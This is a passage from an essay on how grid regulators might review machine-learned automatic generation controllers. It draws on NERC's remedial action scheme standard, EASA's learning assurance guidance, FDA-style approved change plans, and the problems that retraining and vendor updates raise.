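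### The review that remedial action schemes receive

NERC already requires prior review of remedial action schemes, which are automatic systems that take preset actions when particular faults occur. Under standard PRC-012-2, the owner of a new or functionally modified scheme must send the design to the reliability coordinator before putting it into service. The coordinator has four full calendar months to review it, unless the parties agree on another schedule. The owner must resolve any reliability problem the coordinator finds and obtain the coordinator's approval.

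The reviewers look at what the scheme detects, what it does in response, and whether it might interfere with other controls. They also consider what would happen if one component failed or the scheme operated by accident. After approval, the owner must analyse each operation, or failure to operate, within 120 days and test most schemes at least every six years. A planning coordinator must re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years.

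AGC does not fall under this standard because NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme excludes it, along with other generator controls. The exclusion has a practical reason. A typical scheme might disconnect two generators if a certain line fails, so reviewers can list the relevant conditions and simulate them. They can't do that completely for AGC, which acts all day in a wide range of conditions.

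Some of the review would still work well for a learned controller. A coordinator could ask what would happen if the controller stuck at its maximum output, lost half its inputs, or reacted to a neighbour's controller, and none of these questions requires an explanation of the network's weights.

The rule on modifications would be harder to apply. PRC-012-2 treats any change to a scheme's logic as a functional modification unless it only corrects an existing error. Retraining a neural network changes its logic in almost any sense of the word, so the four-month review of such modifications could not keep up with an authority that retrained its controller every night.

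### How European aviation approaches machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further in adapting prior review to neural networks whose workings nobody can interpret. Its guidance, a concept paper updated in 2024, describes "learning assurance", in which the developer has to show that the process that produced the network was sound, from the choice of data to the final software.

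The developer first defines the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. It must then show that its data cover that range, keep the test data separate from the training data, and verify the trained network. The developer must verify the network again after converting it into the form that will run on the aircraft, because the conversion can change the network's behaviour. The system should also detect when its inputs leave the defined range.

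For AGC, the domain might specify ranges of demand, inertia, frequency error and available reserves. The domain for Shamseldein's network would have been narrow, and the unmodified version of his test grid would have been outside it. If the domain had been written down, operators would have known when to use the conventional controller. But a list of ranges can fail to exclude a dangerous combination of ordinary values, such as low demand, low inertia and an outage on a particular line.

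The 2024 guidance covers only networks whose weights are fixed before approval, so a controller that kept learning in service would not qualify. It covers learning from data sets but defers reinforcement learning, the method behind most learned AGC designs. In late 2025, EASA proposed to turn its approach into formal regulatory material, starting with systems that assist people or work alongside them.

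The process is expensive. Aviation can spread the cost over many identical aircraft, while a learned AGC may serve only one balancing authority. Several authorities could split the cost by adopting the same network, but any fault in that network would then be present in all of their systems.

### What NERC and FERC have done about AI

NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time system operations in November 2024. White papers are advisory, so a balancing authority can depart from one without violating a reliability standard.

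The binding measures that have followed concern AI's demand for electricity. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (July 2026) orders NERC to file reliability standards for connecting large computing loads to the grid. Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports that NERC and the grid operator PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November. These measures may make AGC's work easier if they lead data centres to change their demand less abruptly, but they don't set conditions for using a neural network to control power plants.

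Utility Dive reported in September 2026 that New York was auditing how utilities use AI, and that regulators saw new risks to critical infrastructure in a "growing dependency" on it. Such an audit could at least show which utilities use learned software and for what.

### Objections to prior review

One objection is that reviewers may not have the skills to make these checks. A reviewer who accepted the theorems in the stability papers as stated would believe that the grid could recover from more severe disturbances than the proofs cover. One step in the proof by Cui and colleagues treats a term as never negative when it can be slightly negative. The conclusion still holds, because other terms outweigh it as long as the network's curve is not infinitely steep, but a reviewer needs training in control theory to see that. NERC's regional entities are still explaining the basics of AI to the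 industry. In a talk on AI, Texas RE (2026) defined terms as basic as "machine learning".

Different checks need different skills. Reliability coordinators already simulate faults and review remedial action schemes, so their own engineers could judge replay tests, output limits and fallback arrangements. They would need outside specialists mainly to judge proofs and the design of the neural network.

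Another objection is that if every change meant months of waiting for approval, authorities might keep a mediocre controller or even leave a known weakness in place. Exempting the correction of existing errors, as PRC-012-2 does, would reduce the second danger. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices that use AI get advance approval for a plan of specified changes, including how they will test each one. A reliability coordinator could similarly approve a retraining procedure, a set of tests and a limit on output, and let the authority install any version that passed.

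Retraining is the most serious difficulty because it affects each check differently. A proof about one set of weights no longer applies once the weights change, but a proof based on the network's structure still holds, since a network built to be monotone remains monotone after retraining. The new version may still perform worse. An output limit enforced by separate software also stays in place. Replay tests have to be run again, but most of that work can be automated, and a simulated year can be split across several computers to save time.

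All of this depends on the authority knowing that the network has changed. Ampyx Cyber warns that a vendor's model update can alter how an AI tool behaves without going through the utility's process for approving changes. A vendor may also switch on a new feature in a product that the utility approved two years earlier. Ampyx Cyber recommends that utilities start by listing what AI they have, where it runs and what it connects to. For a learned AGC, the authority could also record a digital fingerprint of the approved weights and refuse to start the controller if the file no longer matched it.
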